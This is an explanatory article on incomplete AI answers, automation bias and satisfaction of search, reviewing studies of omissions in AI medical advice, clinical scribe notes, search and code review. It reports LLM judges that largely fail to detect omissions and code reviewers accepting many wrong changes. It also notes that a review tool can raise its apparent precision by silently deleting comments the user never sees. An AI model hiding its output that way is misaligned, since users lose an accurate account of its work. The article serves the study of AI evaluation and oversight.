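# Incomplete AI answers, satisfaction of search and reduced independent checking

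## What goes wrong when an AI answer is incomplete?

People use chatbots, AI-written search summaries and AI review tools to find out what a document contains, what is wrong with a piece of work, or what they should know before making a decision. An answer from one of these tools is incomplete if it leaves out something that matters to the task. Every sentence in an incomplete answer can still be true, and a reader who assumes the answer is complete may stop looking.

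Suppose a contract has ten problems. The owner of a small firm pastes the text into an AI system and asks what is wrong with it. The reply correctly explains six of the problems (the named issues) but leaves out the other four (the omitted issues). The owner gets the other side to fix those six clauses and signs. The contract still contains the other four problems, including an automatic renewal and an unlimited promise to cover the other side's losses. The reply has perfect precision, since everything it lists is a real problem, but its recall (the share of all the issues present that a person or system finds) is only 60 percent.

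Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, created a separate category for answers that are "correct but incomplete". They asked scientists to judge a system's answers about the scientists' own papers. One question was how the engineers had characterized a set of microphones before using them. The system, which ran on a small, now old model, listed the four measurements correctly but left out the calibration frequency and sound level, the calibration equipment and the test conditions. The experts thought a reader with only the list would be misled, because the measurements mean different things under different settings.

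### Two omissions

In the contract case, "omission" can mean that the AI's reply leaves out four problems or that the owner fails to find them in the contract, which was on the desk the whole time. The first does not have to lead to the second. A careful lawyer might read the same reply, go through the contract anyway and catch all four, in which case the gap in the reply does no harm. The owner might also have missed the four problems without any AI, in which case the reply did not cause the loss, though it did not prevent it either.

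In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people who flew simulated aircraft with the help of a computer that announced events and recommended actions. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka defined two errors that such help can produce. An error of omission, which an incomplete answer can cause, happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. An error of commission happens when a person follows the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. If the AI had invented an eleventh problem and the owner had given up a good clause to fix it, the owner would have made an error of commission.

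Both errors belong to what Mosier and Skitka called automation bias, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later experiments and also traced both errors to automation bias under imperfect aids. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes both errors, but draws its examples of overlooked problems from automated systems that are not AI. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that, because of automation bias, a clinician will probably not recover a finding that an AI model leaves out.

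The word "because" in the definition of an omission error means that counting the problems people miss with an aid is not enough, since they might have missed the same ones alone. Skitka therefore compared people working with and without an aid. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events, but it gave no prompt for six of the 100 and a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

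Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unprompted events, while students with it missed 2.44. The detection rate for these identical events was therefore 97 percent without the aid and 59 percent with it (Skitka's own discussion gives 65 percent, which does not fit the means). Students with the aid also underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent.

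Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue against attributing such misses to laziness. If most of what an aid leaves unmarked is harmless, then spending less effort there is a reasonable use of limited time, even if it leads to an occasional miss. They also describe how a person using an aid may search just as thoroughly but want stronger evidence before acting on something the aid did not mark. The contract's owner could read the renewal clause, find it slightly odd, and let it pass because it was not on the list. In a related effect that predates this software, radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. Radiologists called this satisfaction of search. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review it in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, using the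 newer name that cognitive scientists gave it.

### Checking and searching

A false statement is easier to check than an omission. If the AI's reply had wrongly put a notice period of 30 days in clause 9, the owner would know where to look, what would disprove the claim, and when the check was finished. When the reply leaves an issue out, the owner has no claim to check and can't tell from the reply whether that part of the contract is sound. To find the renewal clause, the owner has to read the contract again with some idea of what could be wrong in it.

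Independent checking means consulting a source other than the AI answer, either to test what the answer says or to look for what it leaves out. Looking for omissions takes more work. The owner can test the six named problems by looking up each one in the contract, but has to read the whole contract to find others. If the question was an open one, such as "what should I know before I take this drug?", there is no single document to read through. Someone can also test an answer thoroughly and learn little about what it omits. Confirming all six problems gives good evidence of the reply's precision but weak evidence of its recall, though the owner may well feel that the whole review has been verified.

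Skitka's second experiment fits this account. Some participants received training that explained both errors and told them to verify every directive. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The training made no significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six across the experiment. One plausible reason is that seeing a directive on the screen reminds people to verify it, so they get no reminder to check when a directive is missing.

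Still, people do not always catch more false statements than omissions. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, compared with an average of 2.44 misses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The messages contained planted errors, and the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. A false statement is easier to test than an omission, but readers must first decide to test it, and fluent text gives them little reason to.

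Whether readers notice a gap also depends on how well they know the subject. All ten scientists in the second phase of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study noticed incomplete answers without prompting, and eight noticed that an answer had missed a paper's main point. Only one spotted invented citation details before the researchers introduced a checklist. The scientists had written the papers, so they knew what a good answer should include. One worried that a reader who does not know the paper cannot tell when the system has ignored a whole section. Most readers are in that position, since people tend to ask about what they do not already know.

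### What a partial list adds and what it takes away

An incomplete list can still be a great help. Whether it is, on balance, depends on four quantities:

- r is the share of the issues that the AI names.
- f is the share of those named issues that the person would have found unaided.
- u is the share of the omitted issues that the person would have found unaided.
- v is the share of the omitted issues that the person finds after reading the AI's list.

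Working alone, the person finds rf + (1 − r)u of all the issues. Suppose that with the list the person keeps every named issue, and that all of them are real. Recall is then r + (1 − r)v. Subtracting the unaided figure from the aided one gives the change that the AI brings about:

change in recall = r(1 − f) − (1 − r)(u − v)

The term r(1 − f) is the gain from named issues that the person would otherwise have missed. The other term is the loss. It includes displacement, u − v, which is how much seeing the AI answer lowers a person's detection of omitted issues, compared with working unaided on the same material. If reading the list does not change how well the person searches for the issues it omits, displacement is zero and a partial list can only help.

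In the contract example, the AI names six of the ten problems, so r = 0.6. Let v = 0.25, and let the owner's unaided rates be f = 0.7 and u = 0.5, which assumes that the problems the AI misses are also somewhat harder for people.

| | Unaided | With the AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Six named issues | 4.2 found | 6 found |
| Four omitted issues | 2 found | 1 found |
| All ten | 6.2 found | 7 found |

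Recall rises from 0.62 to 0.70, but detection of the omitted issues halves. An evaluation that reported only total recall would show this improvement but not the drop in detection. The owner in the opening example, who fixed the six issues and signed without looking further, has v = 0 and a recall of 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 the same person would have reached without AI.

The count also treats every problem as equally bad. Suppose each omitted issue matters three times as much as a named one, as it might if the AI is good at spotting drafting slips but poor at spotting problems in the clauses that decide who pays in a dispute. The six named issues then have a total weight of 6 and the four omitted ones a total weight of 12. Unaided, the owner finds problems with a combined weight of 10.2 out of 18, or 0.57 of the total. With the list, the owner finds 9, or 0.50. The list therefore raises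 the number of problems found but lowers the share of harm averted. At these detection rates, this happens whenever an omitted issue matters more than 1.8 times as much as a named one.

Alberdi and colleagues raise the same possibility for medical aids. A tool may reduce misses on common cases but add a few on a rare, difficult class of cases. If misses in that class do more damage, total harm can rise. Even when total harm falls, the tool may have shifted risk from the average patient to patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

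These quantities have rarely been measured, but one experiment comes close. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a test in which 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients, with one dangerous error planted in each patient's list of medicines. The students missed the error 49.1 percent of the time with no alerts and 8.3 percent of the time when the software flagged it. When the software failed to flag it and raised a false alert about a safe medicine instead, they missed it 77.8 percent of the time. That puts u at about 0.51 and v at about 0.22, a displacement of 0.29. If those rates held, the software would have to flag more than about 41 percent of errors for students to find more errors with it than without it.

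Some of the 0.29 may be due to the false alert rather than the missing one. Each patient's list also held only one error, so no student was in exactly the contract owner's situation, with a correct warning about one problem and no mention of a second.

The formula also leaves out errors of commission, because it assumes that everything the AI names is real. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid got about 11 more events right than unaided students among the 88 that it announced correctly. They got about two fewer right among the events it did not announce and about four fewer among those where it gave a wrong directive, so their net gain was about five events.

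Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built an earlier model of this sort for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Their index, which is easy to confuse with displacement, subtracts the reader's failure rate when the software succeeds from the failure rate when it fails. In Lyell and colleagues' data, that difference is 69.5 percentage points, while displacement is 28.7. The larger figure includes the benefit of correct alerts, so it doesn't measure how much worse off a person is when the software fails than with no software. Strigini and colleagues themselves note that someone with wrong advice may not perform like someone with no advice.

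The index developed by Strigini and colleagues shows where improving the software would most reduce missed cancers. In their illustrative example, nine cancers in ten are easy to see. Readers miss 14 percent of the easy ones when the software marks them and 18 percent when it does not. For difficult cancers, they miss 40 percent when the software marks them and 90 percent when it does not. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases lowers the overall miss rate from 18.9 to 18.7 percent, while the same cut on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 percent. Both results assume that readers behave as before. Strigini and colleagues doubt that they would after a large improvement, since people who notice that the software has become more dependable may look less carefully.

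## How often do AI answers leave out something important, and can another AI tell?

To measure what an answer leaves out, someone has to list what it should have contained. In the contract example, a stricter lawyer might have listed twenty problems instead of ten. The same reply, which named six problems, would then have a recall of 30 percent instead of 60. An omission rate therefore depends on who wrote the list and how long it is, as well as on the answer.

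Experts' lists also have gaps. Researchers often grade AI-written clinical notes against notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that 98 such clinicians' notes were compared with the consultation transcripts, and all 98 differed on at least one material point. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts.

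Studies also divide by different totals. Some report the share of answers with at least one omission, while others report the share of all errors that are omissions. The second figure rises when a tool stops inventing facts, even if the tool leaves out as much as before.

### Medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists good and bad things a doctor might do in 100 medical cases. The cases are questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered so that nobody could recognize the patients. The researchers used eight language models to generate the options, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 options, or about 42 per case.

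Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9 according to how far its benefits outweigh its harms. Leaving out an option rated 7 or higher counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower also counted as an error. Leaving out an option rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the option that rating.

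The latest version of the benchmark, from July 2026, covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80 percent of those errors were omissions. In the first version, from December 2025, which covered 31 models, the worst result was 22.2 percent of cases, and 76.6 percent of errors were omissions. Both the systems and the automatic grader changed between versions, so the higher figures are not evidence that models got worse.

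The method partly explains the high share of omissions. An answer that recommended nothing could only make errors of omission, and Wu and colleagues calculate that it could cause severe harm in 37 percent of cases. The worst system's rate was about a third lower than that, and the best system's was more than nine tenths lower. The grader also often marked an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which might not seem part of the question, even to a doctor. The general-purpose models scored better when a prompt asked for complete recommendations, so some of their omissions came from the wording of the question.

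Still, the grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, and nearly every system had lower recall than precision. Wu and colleagues treat the percentages as indicators for their selected cases, not as rates of harm in clinics. The figures describe what could happen if someone assumed an answer was complete and followed it.

### Notes of medical consultations

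AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The transcript shows what the doctor and patient said, so the reference list of facts has a firmer basis than it does for medical advice, but someone still has to decide which facts belong in the note.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. That model and one from a different company then each tried to refute the proposed errors, and a third model broke ties. At least one error survived in 31.3 percent of notes, and at least one omission in 15.4 percent. Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the surviving errors.

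Fox and colleagues summarize earlier audits in which human reviewers found that omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors. In one audit, reviewers compared two products on the same scripted encounters and found that omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's.

Much of the gap between 23 percent and these figures could come from the standard of proof. Fox and colleagues told their panel to reject any proposed error that it could defensibly reject. A reviewer can easily defend an omission by saying that the fact was unimportant, that notes do not usually include it, or that it appears elsewhere in the note. A wrong dose is harder to defend. The panel accepted 32.2 percent of proposed dose errors and 24.6 percent of proposed fabrications, but only 6.1 percent of proposed omissions.

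When Fox and colleagues had the same model review a fifth of the notes again under a lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Between 28 and 97 percent of these notes contained at least one error, depending on the standard. A physician on the research team also reviewed nine proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be real. The 15.4 percent figure is therefore probably low for anyone who wants a full record, though it is close to the 18 percent that physicians reported in a pilot study when they reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes.

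The omission rate also depends on whether researchers count sentences or whole notes. In work that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors compared AI-written notes with transcripts sentence by sentence and found omissions in 3.45 percent of transcript sentences. A consultation has many sentences, so even at that rate, a large share of notes can be missing something.

Fox and the three other authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating the output of AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI output needs checking. However, they did not evaluate a scribe of their own, and they released their prompts and findings.

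### Scientific papers and web search

Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists assess answers about their own papers from memory instead of against a written list. The study gives no omission rate, but eight of the ten scientists in its second phase pointed out, before seeing any checklist, answers that had the general idea but lacked details. Six noticed incomplete definitions, and four noticed that an answer had ignored a relevant section. One answer to a question about the main limitations of a modeling approach discussed computing demands but left out the exponential growth in the number of combinations, which was the paper's central point and the cause of the other limitations.

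Only one scientist noticed without help that an answer to a question about several papers had left one out entirely. Two more noticed once they had a checklist. The study does not establish how often answers had this error, so the count may be low partly because the error was rare.

Some omissions arose before the model wrote anything, because the system first picked out up to 60 sentences that seemed relevant to the question and the model answered from those. In one answer, the model wrote that a paper did not provide specific numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8. This is worse than not mentioning the results, because it gives readers who believe it a reason not to look for them.

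*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared AI-written answers with traditional web search results. The researchers sent about 12,000 real queries to Google in 2024 and again in 2025, and collected 2.8 million results across 243 countries. To measure variety, they used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers and calculated how much the results differed. AI results were less varied than traditional ones in every subject category. The difference remained when the researchers had one model paraphrase a sample of both kinds to remove differences in writing style. AI results also linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to smaller ones.

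Lower variety is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how often AI answers leave out something important. Ten traditional search results repeat one another and include material that has little to do with the question. A good summary should drop the repetition and the irrelevant material, but keep a rare side effect or serious disagreement that only one page describes. Aral and colleagues had no list of what each searcher needed to know, so they cannot use their measure to distinguish useful trimming from the loss of important information.

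### Code review

Programmers increasingly use AI models to review software changes, often ones that other AI models wrote. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The models could read the code and run their own tests. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and the researchers' own reading showed that 55 were wrong.

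| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The best setting caught 55 percent of the wrong changes. Across all three models and three effort levels, reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews. They rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. When they rejected a wrong change, they usually named the defect that the stricter test had exposed.

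The reviewers had to accept or reject a whole change rather than find every defect in it, so these are not quite recall figures. The reference list is open to dispute here too, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written task description may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. A reviewer who accepted one of those changes may have read the task correctly. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review to decide whether a change can go ahead.

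*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) comes closer to measuring recall. Kwon planted a defect in each of eight pieces of code and ran several review setups three times on each. An outside tool found the planted defect in 9 of 24 runs, while three versions of Kwon's own system found it in 14, 18 and 22. With only eight pieces of code, none of these differences is statistically significant. Two runs that began with identical prompts found 15 and 20 defects after their first pass, so much of the spread could be due to chance.

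The study is more useful for showing that tools with similar precision can differ widely in recall. The outside tool made one false claim among 94, and the version of Kwon's system that found 18 defects made none among 178. A user who checked only the comments would have found both almost perfectly accurate, although one had found twice as many planted defects as the other. Kwon also points out that a review tool can raise its precision by deleting doubtful comments before anyone sees them. Some of the deleted comments may be right, and the user can't know that they existed.

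### Can a second model see a gap?

An obvious remedy is to ask another model whether the first one left anything out. An early test of how well models notice missing text gave poor results. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The replies were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs up to 100 percent.

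The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 percent. It reached 95.4 percent on number sequences but only 30.9 percent on code. The researchers also tested three of the models on texts where they had inserted foreign lines instead of removing existing ones. The models scored above 86 percent on code and about 99 percent on poems. On average, they scored about 57 percentage points lower on omissions.

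Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble noticing deleted lines because of how they process text. A model relates each word to other words through a mechanism called attention, which works a little like looking up entries in an index. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no entries to look up. When the researchers put a visible placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing.

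All 14 models are now well out of date, and a current model that can run code could solve the task exactly with an ordinary file-comparison program. A reader with an incomplete answer has a harder problem because they have no complete version to compare it with.

### Removing one fact from a clinical note

The four researchers at Composo studied that harder problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026. Companies that sell AI scribes often use an "LLM judge", a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports errors. To test whether such judges notice missing facts, the researchers needed notes that they knew lacked a specific fact.

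The researchers first had a model list the facts in each consultation transcript, with a supporting quotation for each, and had other models check the list. They then used the list to repair a note of the same consultation until it was as complete as they could make it. Finally, they made flawed copies of the repaired note, each with one fact removed or one statement added or altered.

Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed a later check. The main test used 293 copies with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. Of the 293 copies with an omission, 150 had no trace of the fact, 86 had a fragment of it, and 57 still stated it somewhere else.

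The researchers then tested eight designs for a judge, all using the same model from OpenAI's GPT family. The designs covered every combination of three choices: whether to ask only about the note's accuracy or also about its completeness, whether to ask for a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times.

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed copy below the intact note, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

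This measure favors the judge, which in practice is given one note with no complete version to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Designs that asked for a yes-or-no answer about completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of complete ones.

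### Why rewording failed and listing facts helped

The judge that Composo uses in its own product came with an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, as paired discrimination on omissions went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the figure to 0.556, still close to guessing. The researchers also had an optimization program rewrite the prompts over many rounds, but the improvements disappeared on consultations that were not used in the optimization.

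The researchers' explanation, similar to that of Fu and colleagues, is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look up, so they replaced it with many closed questions. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades how much each remaining fact matters. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

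They also found a method that needs less computation among the prompts the optimization program wrote. With this prompt, a single model lists the facts and then checks them in one reply. The prompt had failed when the model had to answer immediately, but it worked once the model could reason before answering.

| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered statements | Notes with an omission that it flags | Complete notes that it flags |
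|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design with an open question | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one reply | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate checks caught 39.7 percent of the omissions graded critical, while the single reply caught 58.9 percent. Checking each fact separately also made the system worse at detecting false additions, so anyone using this method would need another check for those. The separate checks cost 45 cents a note, compared with about 5 cents for the single reply, but they identified the missing fact, while the single reply provided only a score.

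The list accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Judging each fact separately raised it to 0.79. A single omission is hard to detect from an overall score because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. The system counted 95.3 percent of the listed facts as present in complete notes and 92.9 percent in notes with an omission.

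The test may unfairly favor this method, because the researchers made the flawed notes from lists of facts and the method also works from such lists. They respond that a simpler list-based method with entirely different prompts did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact system every time. But that physician was one of the authors, and nobody outside the team has checked whether the removed facts are ones that clinicians would miss.

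When a fact was missing from the section where it belongs but still stated elsewhere in the note, the separate checks flagged none of the 57 notes and the single reply flagged four. These omissions matter least because the information is still in the note, but a reader who turns to that section would not find it.

### Newer models and real notes

The poor results for ordinary judges come from a model that had to answer without reasoning first, a setting the researchers chose because it is cheap and fast. Letting the model reason at length raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its detection of added and altered statements improved more, widening the gap.

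Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with one of the original prompts. It flagged about 20 percent of the notes that had an omission and at most 3.6 percent of the complete notes. Asking a stronger model an ordinary question can therefore catch some of the omissions that a fact-by-fact check would catch. But in the paired test, Gemini still detected 55 to 68 percent of omissions, compared with 95 to 96 percent of added or altered statements.

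The researchers also tried their methods on 261 of the scribes' notes from Fox and colleagues. At the original settings, the single-reply method flagged 85.1 percent of notes with a known omission, but it flagged 44.2 percent of notes in which the panel had confirmed no error. Some of those flags may have been right, since the panel was strict. After the researchers chose a new threshold to suit these notes, the method flagged 32.2 percent of notes with a known omission and 5.2 percent of those with no confirmed error.

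At those rates, a pass lowers the chance that a note has an omission from 15.4 to 11.5 percent. If a clinic runs the check on 1,000 notes, 154 of them will have an omission. The check will flag about 50 of those and miss 104. It will also flag about 44 of the 846 notes without an omission. Of the 906 notes that pass, 104 will still have an omission, or 11.5 percent. This slightly overstates the check's benefit, because the researchers set the threshold on the same notes they used to measure its performance.

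A second model can also revise an answer instead of grading it. In their medical cases, Wu and colleagues had one model rewrite another's advice or combine several answers. This did not always help, and the results depended mainly on whether a strong model went last. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on a measure combining precision and recall when they revised another model's answer than when they revised their own. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different mistakes, so one can supply what another leaves out.

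This cannot help with an action that none of the models suggests. The benchmark would probably not record such an omission either, because language models also proposed the options that the physicians rated.

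## What is satisfaction of search in radiology, and what causes it?

If a second AI model can't reliably find the gaps in an answer, the reader has to find them, and reading about some issues may make the others harder to notice. Radiologists have known of a similar problem, called satisfaction of search, for more than 60 years. For example, a radiologist who reports a broken rib on a chest X-ray may miss a small tumor. Adamo and colleagues list studies that found such misses in X-rays of the chest, abdomen and skeleton and in scans of patients with several injuries. They also cite a study in which these misses accounted for up to a third of certain reading errors.

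The radiologist W. J. Tuddenham discussed the problem in a 1962 article on reader error, and M. J. Smith discussed it in a 1967 book, *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Both suggested that radiologists search an image for its meaning, feel satisfied when a first abnormality provides one, and stop looking too soon. "Satisfaction of search" takes its name from this explanation, which nobody tested for about 30 years.

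*Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) cites a study of bone X-rays with several abnormalities, in which readers detected about 78 percent of first findings but only about 40 percent of second and third ones. The later findings were probably harder to see, so some of that gap would exist even if finding one abnormality had no effect on finding the next. Ordinary clinical images therefore can't show whether there is such an effect. A fair test has to compare how often readers detect the same abnormality with and without another one in the image.

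### Adding a nodule to an X-ray

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, ran the first such test. They took chest X-rays that showed real abnormalities and made a second version of each with a simulated nodule, a small round spot that can be a sign of cancer. The nodule never overlapped the original abnormality, which looked the same in both versions. Readers examined both versions, and the researchers scored only the readers' reports of the original abnormality. If readers did worse on the version with the nodule, the nodule had to be the cause.

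Readers differ in how sure they want to be before they report an abnormality, so the researchers could not just count how many each reader reported. A cautious reader misses more abnormalities but raises fewer false alarms. Researchers therefore ask readers how confident they are and plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve shows the share of real abnormalities reported and the false-alarm rate at one level of confidence. A reader who becomes more cautious moves along the same curve, while one who gets worse at telling abnormal from normal drops to a lower curve with a smaller area under it. An area of 1 means perfect accuracy, and 0.5 means accuracy no better than guessing.

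When Berbaum and colleagues averaged the readers' individual curves, the area under the curve was significantly smaller with the nodule than without it. When they pooled all the responses into a single curve, the area was again smaller with the nodule, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. A second measure of accuracy was significantly lower with the nodule in both analyses.

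This design shows how the presence of a second abnormality affects readers. They don't have to find the nodule first, or at all, although the explanations of the effect all concern what happens after a reader finds one abnormality.

### Seeing less or reporting less

Researchers later separated two patterns in such results. In a Type I effect, readers report fewer real abnormalities but raise as many false alarms as before, so they are less accurate. In a Type II effect, readers report fewer real abnormalities and also raise fewer false alarms, because they have become more reluctant to report anything else. The contract owner who finds the renewal clause slightly odd but lets it pass would show the same kind of reluctance.

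*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the nodule test with digital images. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images, half of which contained other abnormalities, once with the nodule and once without. This time the nodule had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities. At the midpoint between their strictest and most lenient standards, they reported 34.6 percent of these abnormalities without the nodule and 29.0 percent with it. False reports also fell with the nodule, from 11.5 to 7.5 percent of the images that had no other abnormality.

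When the researchers reanalyzed the older studies, they found a similar reluctance to report abnormalities, along with a real loss of accuracy. Adamo and colleagues classify the early studies, which used film, as mainly Type I and the later digital ones as more often Type II. Nobody knows why the pattern changed, though Berbaum and colleagues suspect changes in how radiologists train and work. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues also found in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* that reports of real abnormalities and false alarms fell together. Fatigue, by contrast, lowered reports of real abnormalities more than false alarms. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016), a spoken checklist did not prevent the reluctance.

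A Type II effect still leaves real abnormalities out of the report. But the term "satisfaction of search" covers two different problems, since some readers notice an abnormality and don't report it, while others can't tell it from normal tissue.

### Finding a T among Ls

Few radiologists have time for experiments, and medical images are hard to control, so psychologists developed a simpler search task. *Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (Fleck, Samei and Mitroff, 2010) reports ten experiments with people who had no training in this kind of search. In the standard task, a screen shows many small shapes, each made of two bars. The targets are Ts, and the distractors have their bars slightly off-center, so they look more like Ls. Some Ts are dark and stand out, while others are as faint as most of the distractors. A display can contain no T, one T or two, and the person clicks on each T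 they find and then ends the search.

People find a faint letter T less often when the display also contains a dark one, so the effect doesn't depend on medical training or on anything peculiar to X-rays. Psychologists switched to the name "subsequent search misses" because "satisfaction" implied a cause for which they had no conclusive evidence.

Because the theories concern what happens after someone finds a first target, many psychologists counted only the two-target displays in which the person found the dark T first. They compared how often people found the faint T in those displays with how often they found it when it appeared alone. This method makes the effect look larger than it is and can show an effect where none exists.

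*A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) explains the error with an example. Suppose people find a faint T 65 percent of the time and a dark T 90 percent of the time, and that finding one has no effect on finding the other. In 1,000 displays with both, they would find both Ts in 585, only the dark one in 315, only the faint one in 65 and neither in 35.

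Suppose also that when they find both, they find the dark T first 80 percent of the time, or in 468 displays. The usual method then gives a success rate for the faint T of 468 out of 783 displays (468 plus 315), or 59.8 percent. Finding the dark T seems to have lowered the rate by about five percentage points, although we assumed that it had no effect.

The loss comes from excluding the 117 displays in which people found both Ts, but the faint one first. The faint T was probably easy to spot in those displays. The 65 percent rate for a faint T on its own includes such easy displays, so the comparison is unfair.

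### Correcting the estimate

In 2019 Stephen Adamo and three other researchers tried to fix this with matched displays. They made two copies of each display with two Ts, replacing one of the Ts in each copy with a distractor and leaving everything else in place. If they excluded a two-T display because the person found the faint T first, they could exclude the matching single-T display too.

Matching displays by layout works only if the layout determines how hard the faint T is to find. Becker and colleagues checked this in the 2019 data using how quickly people found each T when it appeared alone. Based on those times, people should have found the faint T first in fewer than half of the layouts that the matching method excluded. The same display can be harder on some occasions than others, perhaps because a person's attention varies, so matching layouts removes only a little of the bias.

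Becker and colleagues instead calculate the detection rate that the usual method would produce if finding one target had no effect on finding the other:

expected rate = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

Here p is the detection rate for the faint T on its own, and s is the share of displays in which the person finds the dark T first, among those where they find both. In the example, p is 0.65 and s is 0.8, so the expected rate is 0.52 / 0.87, or 59.8 percent. Only a rate below this would be evidence of a real effect. If people always found the dark T first, s would be 1 and the expected rate would equal p, so there would be no bias to correct.

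The choice of method greatly affects the effect size, which is the average drop in detection divided by how much that drop varied from person to person. The table shows four effect sizes calculated from the same 30 people in the 2019 experiment.

| Two-target displays counted | Compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Dark T found, in either order | All displays with only a faint T | 0.93 |
| Dark T found first | All displays with only a faint T | 1.63 |
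| Dark T found first | Matching displays with only a faint T | 1.50 |
| Dark T found first | Rate expected by Becker and colleagues | 0.95 |

The correction cut the usual estimate by about 40 percent, and a version that used search times to estimate s cut it by about half. A clear effect remained in both cases. In Becker and colleagues' own two experiments, 59 students searched for a T and an O. The usual method showed a significant effect for both letters, but after the correction, the data favored no effect over some effect by at least 4.5 to 1.

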